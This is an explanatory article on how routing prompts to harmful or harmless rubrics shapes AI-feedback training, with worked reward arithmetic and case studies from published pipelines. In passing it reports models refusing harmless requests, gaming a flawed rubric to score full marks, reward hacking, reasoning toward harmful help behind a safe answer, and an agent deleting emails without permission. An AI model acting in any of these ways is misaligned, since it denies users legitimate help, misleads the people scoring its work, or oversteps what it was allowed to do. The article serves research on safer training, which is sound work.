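# How errors in choosing the rubric corrupt AI feedback for alignment

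## Rubrics, AI judges and the step that chooses between them

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a second language model grades the answers of the model being trained, and training makes highly graded kinds of answers more common. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people do the grading. Either way, the grader needs criteria, and the right criteria depend on the request. An answer to a cooking question might be graded on accuracy and clarity, but if the request is for help with a crime, developers usually want the model to decline without lecturing. Many training pipelines therefore first label each prompt as harmful or harmless, or assign it a finer safety category, and the label determines which criteria the grader applies. If a harmful request is labeled harmless, the answer can end up graded on how fully it helps.

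### From a prompt to an update

A round of training starts with a prompt from a dataset. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several responses to it. A judge, which is another language model, scores each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses like the high scorers more likely and responses like the low scorers less likely. This repeats for thousands of prompts. The policy normally receives only a number for each response, without the rubric or an explanation of the score.

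*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the term RLAIF. A model wrote two responses to a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, and a feedback model picked the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. A separate preference model learned to predict those choices and supplied the reward during reinforcement learning. People still judged helpfulness, so the training data combined 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness with 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The two kinds of prompt were therefore already judged by different criteria, although a single preference model was trained on both sets of comparisons.

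AI feedback has spread in large part because it costs less than human feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of an AI label at under a cent. He also says that, as a rule of thumb, human labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased. Random errors tend to average out over a large dataset, but a model that misreads a certain kind of prompt will probably misread it every time.

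### A rubric turned into a single number

More recent pipelines often skip the preference model and use the judge's scores directly as the reward. Rubrics suit this use well because they have a structure that a bare overall grade lacks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric by its explicit and organised criteria, which a grader can separate and check one at a time.

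The clearest worked case is from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. For each question a stronger language model wrote a rubric, usually with a reference answer to work from, and labelled every item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. In one version of the method the judge gives a yes or no on each item, and the reward is:

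reward = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria)

One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast has its own risks. The table applies a shortened form of their rubric, with the weights they assigned to each label, to three imaginary responses.

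| Criterion | Label | Weight | Recommends the full 780 mEq | Safe dose, no working | Safe dose with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | no | yes | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 | no | yes | yes |
| Shows the working, then the reduced dose | Important | 0.7 | no | no | yes |
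| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | yes | no | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | no | no | no |
| Warns against correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | no | yes | yes |
| **Weight met, out of 5.3** | | | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| **Reward** | | | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The response with the dangerous dose still scores 0.32. In a weighted sum, no single failure can disqualify a response, so credit for the arithmetic partly offsets a recommendation that could hurt the patient. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights somewhat brittle. They got their best results overall when the judge read the whole rubric and returned one grade from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, that version beat a judge with no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms.

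Judges also misapply criteria. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a judge grade student answers to college chemistry questions that people had already graded item by item. They put each criterion to the judge in a separate call so that its verdict on one wouldn't affect the next. The judge agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. Such mistakes add error to the reward, but they are a different problem from using the wrong rubric, because a judge could apply every criterion correctly even if the rubric didn't suit the prompt.

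### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The reward still has to become an update. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and Gunjal and colleagues used with 16 responses per prompt. GRPO compares each response with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the response's advantage:

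advantage = (the response's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If we add a fourth response to the three in the table, one so vague that it meets none of the criteria and earns 0, the rewards are 0.94, 0.49, 0.32 and 0. Their mean is 0.44 and their standard deviation is 0.34, which gives advantages of about +1.48, +0.15, −0.35 and −1.29. The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage. Most implementations also limit how far one update can move the policy.

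The standard deviation used above divides the sum of squared differences by the number of responses, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training models to reason. Dividing by one less than that number would lower the top advantage to 1.28. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the update rule, notes that the choice of divisor affects the estimate. It also adds a small constant to the denominator of the advantage to avoid dividing by zero when all the responses score the same. In that case every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

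Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences between scores. Suppose three responses score 0.50 and one scores 0.52. The last gets an advantage of 1.73, exactly what it would get if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. A slim lead under the chosen criteria can therefore change the policy as much as a large one. Lambert discusses this as a known bias of GRPO, along with a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves the division out. The drawback of that variant is that a hard question on which only one attempt in many succeeds carries less weight.

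### Why different prompts need different criteria

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers wanted a model to respond in three situations. Requests for criminal advice, hateful content or illegal sexual content call for a "hard refusal", in which the model briefly apologizes and says it can't help, without judgmental language. A message from someone who wants to harm themselves calls for a "soft refusal", which acknowledges the person's emotional state but still declines to give methods. The model should comply with ordinary requests and with those that only touch on harmful material, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

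The researchers broke these wishes down into yes-or-no statements about a response. One is that the response complies with at least part of the request. A yes puts the response in the lowest class under the hard-refusal rules, while a no puts it there under the compliance rules. Because the same fact can count for or against a response depending on the prompt, a single list with fixed weights can't score both cases properly.

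Mu and colleagues observed that language models classify more accurately when the question is small and specific than when they must rate a response against a large policy. This is a practical reason not to write one long rubric with conditions in it ("if the request is harmful, then..."). Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list for all prompts did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because it missed what the particular question required. Their prompts came from medicine and science, so the result applies to safety training only by analogy.

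Scoring everything for harmlessness doesn't work either. As Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. They saw a milder form of this in their earlier work, where crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts and the assistant learned to avoid controversial questions altogether.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) arranges the options by how specific the criteria are to the prompt. They range from a fixed set of principles for every prompt, to a rubric for each domain or category, to a separate rubric for each prompt. Every option except the fixed set needs a router, which matches prompts to criteria. The router may be a classifier, a label stored in the dataset, a small network that weighs several reward models, or a language model. A language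 model that writes a new rubric for each prompt is in effect the router.

### Two prompts through a two-rubric pipeline

A simple pipeline might have a helpfulness rubric and a refusal rubric. The first prompt is a question about getting red wine out of a wool jumper. The router labels it harmless, which selects the helpfulness rubric. The policy writes four responses: two give good instructions, one gives instructions that would shrink the jumper, and one declines because the question mentions alcohol. The judge scores all four for accuracy, completeness and willingness to answer. The good instructions score highest, so the update makes the policy more likely to give answers like them and less likely to refuse needlessly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a similar real setup for harmless prompts, in which a reward model scores helpfulness and a judge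 checks whether the response is a refusal.

The second prompt asks for working instructions for a serious crime. The router labels it harmful, and the label selects the refusal rubric, which has criteria for declining, leaving out usable instructions and not scolding. The four responses this time are a short and civil refusal, a refusal with a lecture, a refusal that then gives away half of the answer, and full compliance. The civil refusal gets the highest score and full compliance gets the lowest, so the update moves the policy toward civil refusal and away from compliance.

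In both cases, the router chooses the rubric after the prompt arrives and before the judge scores anything. If the label is stored, it may be months older than the training run. This kind of router uses only the prompt, so nothing in the responses can correct a wrong label, even if a response is full of criminal instructions.

The label also sets the criteria for every response in the group. If it is wrong, GRPO ranks all four or sixteen responses by the wrong standard, with no sign of an error, whereas a judge's mistake on one response distorts only that response's score.

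### Counting a router's mistakes

A router that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless can make two mistakes. It can label a harmful prompt harmless, which is a false negative, or label a harmless prompt harmful, which is a false positive. Suppose that 1,000 prompts include 50 harmful ones, and the router labels them like this:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
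| **Harmful prompts** | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| **Harmless prompts** | 20 (false positives) | 930 | 950 |
| **Total** | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the router labels harmful, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate. Precision is the share of prompts labelled harmful that really are harmful, here 40 of 60, or 67%. In the two-rubric pipeline, the 10 false negatives go to the helpfulness rubric and the 20 false positives go to the refusal rubric.

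Accuracy alone is a poor measure of either mistake. This router is right on 970 of 1,000 prompts (97%) but still misses a fifth of the harmful ones. A router that labelled every prompt harmless would be right 95% of the time but catch no harmful prompts.

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so a developer can adjust the threshold to make fewer mistakes of one kind at the expense of more of the other. With a lower threshold, the same router might catch 48 of the 50 harmful prompts but also flag 100 harmless ones, which would raise recall to 96% and lower precision to 32%.

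## Training pipelines in which a prompt label selects the reward

The two-rubric pipeline above simplifies a design that AI companies and university groups have published many times since 2023. The published versions differ mostly in how they label prompts. Sometimes a classifier assigns the label, but often the label is just the dataset that the prompt came from.

### Llama 2: a tag on the prompt and a check on the response

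Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, is a useful first case because Meta published both a formula for its routing step and some error rates. The model is now mainly of historical interest, and its feedback came from people rather than from an AI judge.

Meta trained two reward models on human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Its researchers also tagged the prompts in their dataset that might draw out unsafe responses. During reinforcement learning, the score of a response was:

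- the safety model's score, if the prompt had a tag or if the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness model's score in all other cases

Meta then rescaled this score and subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Meta used two models because a single one would have to both pick the better of two responses and work out whether the prompt was an attempt to get something harmful. Meta's test results give this some support. On helpfulness comparisons where people had a strong preference, the helpfulness model matched their choice 80.7% of the time and the safety model only 64.6%. On safety comparisons with a strong preference, the safety model matched it 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%.

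The helpfulness model judged safety nearly as well as the safety model, probably because Meta had included safety comparisons in its training data. A harmful prompt that lost its tag would therefore still go to a reward model with some ability to judge safety. A rubric that lists only accuracy, completeness and willingness to answer lacks this protection because it has no safety criterion.

The 0.15 threshold was a second safeguard that applied to every response, so an unsafe answer could still get a safety score when the prompt had no tag. On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 but a recall of 0.55, so it missed nearly half of the unsafe responses.

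Suppose, for a rough estimate, that the tag misses 10% of harmful prompts (an invented figure). Of 1,000 unsafe responses to harmful prompts, 100 would then answer untagged prompts. The threshold would catch 55 of those, and the helpfulness model would score the other 45, or 4.5% of the total. Without the threshold it would score all 100, so even a rather weak check on the response more than halves the number of unsafe responses scored for helpfulness.

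This assumes the two errors are independent, which is optimistic. An innocently worded harmful request could easily get past the tagging and also lead the safety model to give the answer a good score. If this happened with every harmful request the tagging missed, the share would be back at 10%.

### Rule Based Rewards: a moderation model picks the response type

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (2024) uses an AI judge and a finer set of labels. Mu and colleagues started from two documents. The content policy sorts requests into four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) and into categories within each area. The behavior policy assigns each category one of the three response types from the previous section: hard refusal, soft refusal or comply.

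Prompts on the same subject can be of different types. A request for malware and a request to summarize a news story about a crime both fall under criminal advice, but the model should give a hard refusal to the first and comply with the second. Under self-harm, the model should write a story in which a character dies by suicide, but should give a soft refusal to someone who says they want to die. A router that relies mostly on alarming words will misclassify many of these prompts.

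For their experiments, Mu and colleagues trained an automatic moderation model along the lines of OpenAI's existing moderation service and used it to collect and label about 6,700 safety-related prompts.

The response type determines which features of a response count. There are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. Most are probabilities, estimated by the judge, that a particular proposition is true of the response, such as that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user. The others are the probabilities that the response belongs to each of five overall classes, which run from ideal to disallowed. The reward is then:

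total reward = helpfulness score + (w₁ × feature₁) + (w₂ × feature₂) + … + (wₙ × featureₙ)

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. On prompts that call for a hard refusal, that model did not separate perfect refusals from answers with disallowed content. The ranking therefore has to come from the rule features, and the response type determines which features are used.

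To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses of known quality to each prompt. For a hard-refusal prompt these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response containing the disallowed content. They then adjusted the weights to minimize a loss over pairs of responses:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

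The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.4, the loss is 0.4, and the fitting procedure changes the weights to widen the gap. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The label matters at this stage too, since it determines which of the four responses counts as best. Mu and colleagues also used the ideal responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to imitate given answers. A wrong response type can therefore affect the example answers, the fitted weights and the reward. The effect on the weights is probably small, because each set is fitted to many prompts.

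Mu and colleagues had human labels for the same prompts because they also trained a comparison model on human ratings. People agreed with the automatic label on 85% of the prompts that the moderation model had marked comply, 90% of those marked hard refusal and 96% of those marked soft refusal. Because there are only three labels, people must have wanted some kind of refusal for the other 15% of the comply group.

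The following table combines those rates with the number of training prompts of each type. The agreement rates are rounded, so the inner cells could be off by about 15.

| | Automatic label: comply | Automatic label: refuse (hard or soft) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human label: refuse (hard or soft)** | 428 | 2,764 | 3,192 |
| **Human label: comply** | 2,427 | 252 | 2,679 |
| **Total** | 2,855 | 3,016 | 5,871 |

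If the human labels are right, the router sent about 13% of the prompts that should have been refused to the rules for compliance, and wrongly flagged about 9% of the prompts that deserved an answer. Some of the disagreements will be human mistakes or prompts on which careful people differ. The team also deliberately included many borderline prompts to discourage needless refusals, so a more ordinary mix would probably give lower error rates. Still, these errors occurred at a large company labelling prompts for its own written policy.

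The trained models nevertheless behaved well. Researchers on the team who knew the policies rated responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them:

| Model | Free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

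F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a model must do well on both to score highly. The model trained with Rule Based Rewards had the best balance, but it produced some unsafe content, while the model trained on human ratings produced none. In a larger test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, an automatic check found no unsafe content in 96.0% of the Rule Based Rewards model's responses, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on human ratings.

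This gap can't be attributed to the missed prompts alone, because the two models differed in more than whether their prompt labels were human or automatic. People scored the responses for the model trained on human ratings, while a language model scored them for the other, and the example answers came from different places. The model trained on human ratings was also more cautious. Its first version refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set, and even after the team corrected the data it refused about 15% of them. Refusing that readily makes unsafe answers less likely however good the labels are. Isolating the router's effect would require keeping the rules and the judge fixed and training one model on the automatic labels and another on the human ones.

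### When the dataset is the label

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a simpler kind of router. Mathematics, coding and logic questions get a rule-based reward for correct answers. Every other query belongs to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and only that dataset's reward model scores the responses, which is called hard routing. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared, while the safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

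The two reward models also score different parts of the response. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a final answer. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the safety model scores both. If a harmful prompt were in the helpfulness dataset, the response would therefore not be scored for safety, and neither model would score the reasoning.

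DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second round of reinforcement learning. It had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers. The short run also limits how long a mislabeled prompt can influence the model, although DeepSeek did not choose it for that reason.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, give a more detailed version of the same idea. Their method, TARS, trains a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason about safety before it answers. The harmful prompts come from two public safety datasets and from attacks that the team generated against its own model. The harmless ones come from a general instruction dataset and from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The total reward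 is a format score, which is 1 if the reasoning is laid out properly and 0 otherwise, multiplied by one of two scores:

- for harmful prompts, a safety score based on OpenAI's moderation tool
- for harmless prompts, a score between 0 and 1 from a general reward model that measures how well the answer does the task

The moderation tool rates an answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm, and the safety score depends only on the highest rating. If that rating is below 0.1, the safety score is 1. Otherwise the score is 1 minus that rating, so an answer whose highest rating is 0.4 gets 0.6.

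The labels are only as reliable as the datasets they come from. Language models created the OR-Bench prompts by writing harmful prompts, rewriting them to be harmless, and filtering the results. If a prompt were still harmful after this process, TARS would reward the model for complying with it.

Kim and colleagues' experiments also provide evidence on whether routing is worthwhile. They first trained a model on harmful prompts alone, with only the safety reward. The reward quickly reached its ceiling, the responses became much shorter, and the model started to refuse harmless questions too. A model can easily earn a high safety score without thinking. If asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, it can refuse, say that cocktails are sweet, or return nothing, and each response counts as safe.

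They compared two remedies. The first, a split reward, mixed in harmless prompts with their own helpfulness reward, which requires a label for every prompt. The second applied the general reward model to the harmful prompts as well, so that a single reward covered both kinds. Both remedies gave nearly the same trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions, but the split reward covered a wider range of it, so a developer could get a safer model by accepting more refusals. They recommend the split reward and call it more effective in their description of the method, which suggests a larger difference than the results show.

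This result supports routing more as a means of control than as a way to get a better model at any given point. If it holds for larger models, a developer with unreliable labels might lose fairly little by using a single reward. One experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't settle whether it does, and the result also depends on how well the single reward model already weighs safety against helpfulness.

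### Separate rewards in 2026

More recent research still divides prompts into harmful and harmless, but uses the label to control more elaborate rewards. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason their way toward helping with a harmful request but then give a safe final answer, or the reverse. Their method, SARA, rewards the reasoning as well as the answer, but only on harmful prompts. They took 1,000 harmful prompts from the public dataset SafeChain and 1,000 harmless ones from another, FalseReject, so the source dataset is again the label.

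For a harmful prompt, the reward is:

reward = ½ × (safety of the reasoning × earliness) + ½ × safety of the final answer

Earliness measures how soon the model recognizes that the request is harmful and uses that to refuse or change course. If the reasoning has N sentences and k of them come before the first sentence in which the model does this, earliness is 1 − k/N. If there is no such sentence, earliness is 0.

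For example, suppose the reasoning has 20 sentences and the model recognizes the harm in the sixth. Five sentences come before it, so earliness is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. If the reasoning scores 0.8 for safety and the final refusal scores 1, the reward is ½ × 0.8 × 0.75 + ½ × 1 = 0.80.

For a harmless prompt, the reward depends only on a judge's rating of the answer, from 0 (fully helpful) to 10 (a complete refusal). The reward is 1 minus a tenth of the rating. The refusal that earned 0.80 in the example would earn 0 if its prompt were in the harmless dataset.

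Zhou and colleagues trained two models this way. The 8-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score on OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts rose from 67.6% to 91.2%. When attackers put compliant text at the start of its reasoning, its final answers were safe 97.4% of the time, up from 87.9%. The 14-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score, already high, fell from 97.8% to 96.8%, while its safety under the same attack rose from 53.7% to 95.9%. These results show that split rewards can work well when the labels are mostly right. They don't separate the effect of the split from that of the new reward for reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues compared reward variants only for the safety part.

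In other papers from the same year, the label controls different parts of the training. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), it selects the AI judge's instructions. For harmful data, the judge rewards refusals and penalizes compliance. For harmless data, it checks whether the model understood that a sensitive-sounding request was innocent and gave a useful answer. According to the paper, the two sets of instructions are meant to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

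*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses the label to change how many points a response can earn. A safe answer gets 1.5 points for safety if the prompt is harmful, but 0.5 if the prompt is only sensitive, plus another point if the model complies with the sensitive prompt. The reward draws on the rule-based approach of Mu and colleagues, but an open safety model, Qwen-3-Guard, supplies the scores.

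In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), a reward model scores every response for safety, usefulness and honesty, and the prompt's label determines how to combine the scores. Safety takes priority on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, the formula includes a minimum, so a very safe but useless answer can't get a high reward from its safety score alone. A harmless label also adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior. This is meant to keep the model from becoming more cautious on ordinary requests, but if a harmful prompt is mislabeled as harmless, the penalty would hold the model to its behavior before safety training.

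The label can matter even where it does not select a reward. In *EOPSA* (2026), a model learns from a teacher, which is a version of itself given extra instructions. For prompts labelled harmful, the instructions tell the teacher to conclude that the request must be refused and to refuse without partial compliance. For prompts labelled harmless, they tell it that the request is safe and that it "must NOT refuse". Both sets of instructions present the label as fact. A capable teacher might still detect that a prompt is mislabelled, but to act on that it would have to go against a direct instruction.

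### A written policy for each kind of harm

Several pipelines use finer labels than harmful and harmless, and use them to pick a passage of written policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to know its safety specifications and reason about them. Each training prompt has a safety category, and each category has its own version of the specification. The process goes roughly like this:

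1. A reasoning model receives the prompt together with the specification for its category, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A reward model that can also see the specification filters out the poor examples.
3. The model in training learns to imitate the remaining examples, with the specification removed from the prompt, so that it has to recall the rules for itself.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, and the same reward model scores the responses with the specification in view.

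The category thus affects both the examples and the reward. OpenAI does not state in its announcement what assigns the category. After training, no label is needed because the model has to identify which rules apply to a user's request, so it is important that the training examples matched requests to the right rules.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built an open dataset on the same principle and did describe their router. They collected about 41,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort them into eight categories, such as self-harm, criminal behavior and privacy. Each category had a policy with an objective and a set of rules. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then answered each instruction given the policy, and GPT-4o scored the results on whether they were safe, whether they applied the relevant rules of the assigned policy, and whether the reasoning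 made sense. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. From these, Wang and colleagues chose 1,000 that were well spread across categories and sources, and used them for supervised fine-tuning.

A filter this strict will remove many bad answers, but it is not designed to find wrong categories. It compares the answer with the policy the router chose, so a well-argued answer under the wrong policy could still pass. The same model does both the sorting and the scoring, so the scoring is less likely to catch a misunderstanding made in the sorting.

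The right category can be uncertain. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o filed a request for a deceptive email to steal someone's banking details under privacy, but it could just as well have gone under criminal behavior. Allowing GPT-4o to choose more than one category helps with such cases. Choosing the wrong category is probably less serious than confusing harmful with harmless, because every instruction in the collection is harmful and no category's policy is meant simply to reward compliance. It could still do damage where the right responses differ, for instance if someone in despair got the curt refusal meant for a criminal.

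The reinforcement learning stage doesn't have to use the category. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained smaller models on the 41,000 labelled instructions that Wang and colleagues collected. The category selected the policy that a stronger model saw when it wrote the example answers. For the filtering and the later reinforcement learning, they used a single safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, as the reward model. A wrong category could therefore spoil an example answer without changing the reward model.

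They also found that models trained this way still sometimes gave unsafe answers, and that these answers were unusually close to how the model behaved before safety training. When they sampled eight answers to each prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. So an unsafe answer from such a model is not good evidence of a labelling mistake, because the training may have used the right policy but not changed the model's behavior enough.

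*ESSA*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, develops a separate set of safety specifications for each combination of subject area and task. More specific rules should reduce both needless refusals and missed harms, but the router now has to identify both the subject area and the task correctly. If it gets each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will pick the right specifications for only about 90% of prompts.

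## What counts as a misrouted prompt, and how often it happens

A router misroutes a prompt when it sends the prompt to criteria other than those that apply to it under the developer's written policy. The written policy is the document that sets out how the model should respond to each kind of request, such as OpenAI's content and behavior policies in the previous section. (It is unrelated to "the policy" in the sense of the model in training.)

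The definition depends on which criteria the router picks, because a wrong label is sometimes harmless. For example, a router that confused a request for hateful content with one for criminal advice would still pick OpenAI's criteria for a hard refusal.

Whether a prompt is misrouted also depends on whose policy is in force. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) point out in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that a response that suits a creative writing assistant may break a financial service's compliance rules. The same label can therefore route a prompt correctly at one company and misroute it at another.

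### Telling misrouting apart from other faults

A response can get a bad score for reasons that have nothing to do with the router. Each fault has its own test:

| Fault | Test |
|---|---|
| Misrouting | Would the correct label alone have fixed the score? |
| Judge error | Would a careful reader applying the same rubric have given a different score? |
| Rubric gap | Would a new or more exact criterion have fixed the score, with the same label and judge? |
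| Gaming the rubric | Do the wrong scores go mainly to responses written to win points under this rubric? |
| Missing category | Does every label in the taxonomy lead to the wrong criteria? |

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how common judge error might be. Its AI judge decided whether a model had described a user's intent faithfully, and agreed with a domain expert on 74% of 100 examples. A second person agreed with the expert 80% of the time, so some of the AI judge's disagreements probably reflect hard examples more than a bad judge. Relabeling the prompts wouldn't remove either kind of disagreement.

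*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a rubric gap with a question about the capital of France. A language model generated a rubric that checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that names Paris but puts it in Asia gets full reward.

A model games a rubric when it finds such a flaw and exploits it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) includes a task that asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, using only documents that don't contain one. A generated rubric mistakenly gave credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that there had been no prevention trials. A model that had read the rubric answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36. This kind of attack worked on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. These rates are uncertain,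 because on a harder set of 45 tasks, changing only the system that verified the answers moved the rate from 33% to 76%.

As an example of a missing category, *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission. This is unsafe under rules written for agents, but it may not fit any category in a taxonomy of harmful content or cyberattacks, in which case even a perfect router has no correct label to choose.

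Faults can also occur together. Suppose a harmful prompt goes to the helpfulness rubric and a response with partial instructions scores well. If the same judge scores that response low under the refusal rubric, the fault was misrouting. If the score is still high, the refusal rubric or the judge is also at fault, and correcting the prompt's label would not have been enough.

### Which labels go wrong, and why

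A false negative occurs when the router misses a harmful prompt, and a false positive occurs when it flags a harmless one. In pipelines with finer labels, the router can also make wrong-category errors, in which it recognizes a prompt as harmful but picks the rubric for a different kind of harm.

Wrong-category errors seem to be the most common of these. Mo and colleagues combined nine datasets into 32,460 conversations with 15 unsafe categories. They trained five specialist classifiers for broad areas such as cybersecurity and physical harm, plus a router that selects which of them to run on each conversation. Their best version had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 91.5 for telling unsafe conversations from safe ones, but only 72.2 for naming the right categories. Naming the categories is difficult partly because 35% of the unsafe conversations belong to more than one.

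The experiments also compared two routers using the same five specialists. The category score was 70.6 with the smallest trained router and 55.4 with one that followed the most similar past examples, so the 15-point difference comes from routing alone.

How the errors are distributed also matters. Random errors, such as a tired annotator's slips, tend to average out, but systematic errors are concentrated in one language, framing or topic, where there may be few correct labels to offset them. A router with a 5% miss rate could be missing one harmful prompt in twenty on every subject, or every harmful prompt in a language that accounts for 5% of all harmful prompts.

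Other errors occur when someone deliberately words a request to look harmless. These errors affect training as well as deployed systems, because many safety datasets include disguised requests on purpose. Ferrao and colleagues used a group of classifiers to find the prompts with the most uncertain classifications in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and 70% of the prompts they selected were labeled "adversarial" in the dataset. A router is therefore likely to be least reliable on the prompts that developers included to make the model robust.

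### Hard cases

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) separates intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm, from content, meaning harmful material anywhere in the conversation. A single label mixes the two up. Someone who asks for a summary of an abusive forum thread has no harmful intent, even if the summary repeats some of the abuse. The same is true of someone who wants a hateful post classified. OpenAI's rules tell the model to comply with that request, so a router that sends it to a refusal rubric has over-flagged it. A request to translate the post is a closer call, because the output is new hateful text that someone could post. A written policy should explicitly settle how to label translation requests, which have no correct label until it does.

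A router can misroute requests for self-harm fiction in either direction. It can send the kind of suicide story that OpenAI's rules allow to a refusal rubric, or treat a request for methods as harmless because it is framed as a story. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier, reports that several of the harmful prompts the classifier missed were set inside elaborate fiction or role-play. The right rubric depends on what the story would have to contain, so a router that goes by genre will misroute some of these requests whichever label it gives the genre.

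A prompt that asks a dual-use technical question, such as how a known piece of malware spreads, often doesn't reveal whether the person asking is a defender or an attacker. If the written policy allows the question, "harmless" is the correct label even when the person turns out to be an attacker, because the router can only be judged on the information it had. But if the policy is to explain the general mechanism and withhold working code, neither a pure helpfulness rubric nor a pure refusal rubric fits, and the fault is the lack of a category for such prompts.

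Deciding what counts as misrouted is even harder in a conversation. Suppose a user asks two innocent questions, then reveals in the third turn that the answers are for hurting someone. One version of the method in *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) labels a conversation by its first malicious prompt. Under that approach, the first two turns were correctly routed as harmless, and the router makes a mistake only if it sends the third to the helpfulness rubric too.

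This works only if there is a first malicious prompt. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define a kind of conversation in which each turn looks low-risk by itself but the whole violates the policy, for instance because the user has split a forbidden request into innocent pieces. The reverse also happens. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) studies conversations in which the user opens with a request that looks harmful and later explains a benign purpose.

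It therefore makes sense to label the conversation up to the response that the judge will score, and the router needs that whole history as input. A router given only the latest message will misroute some of these conversations, however accurate it is on single messages.

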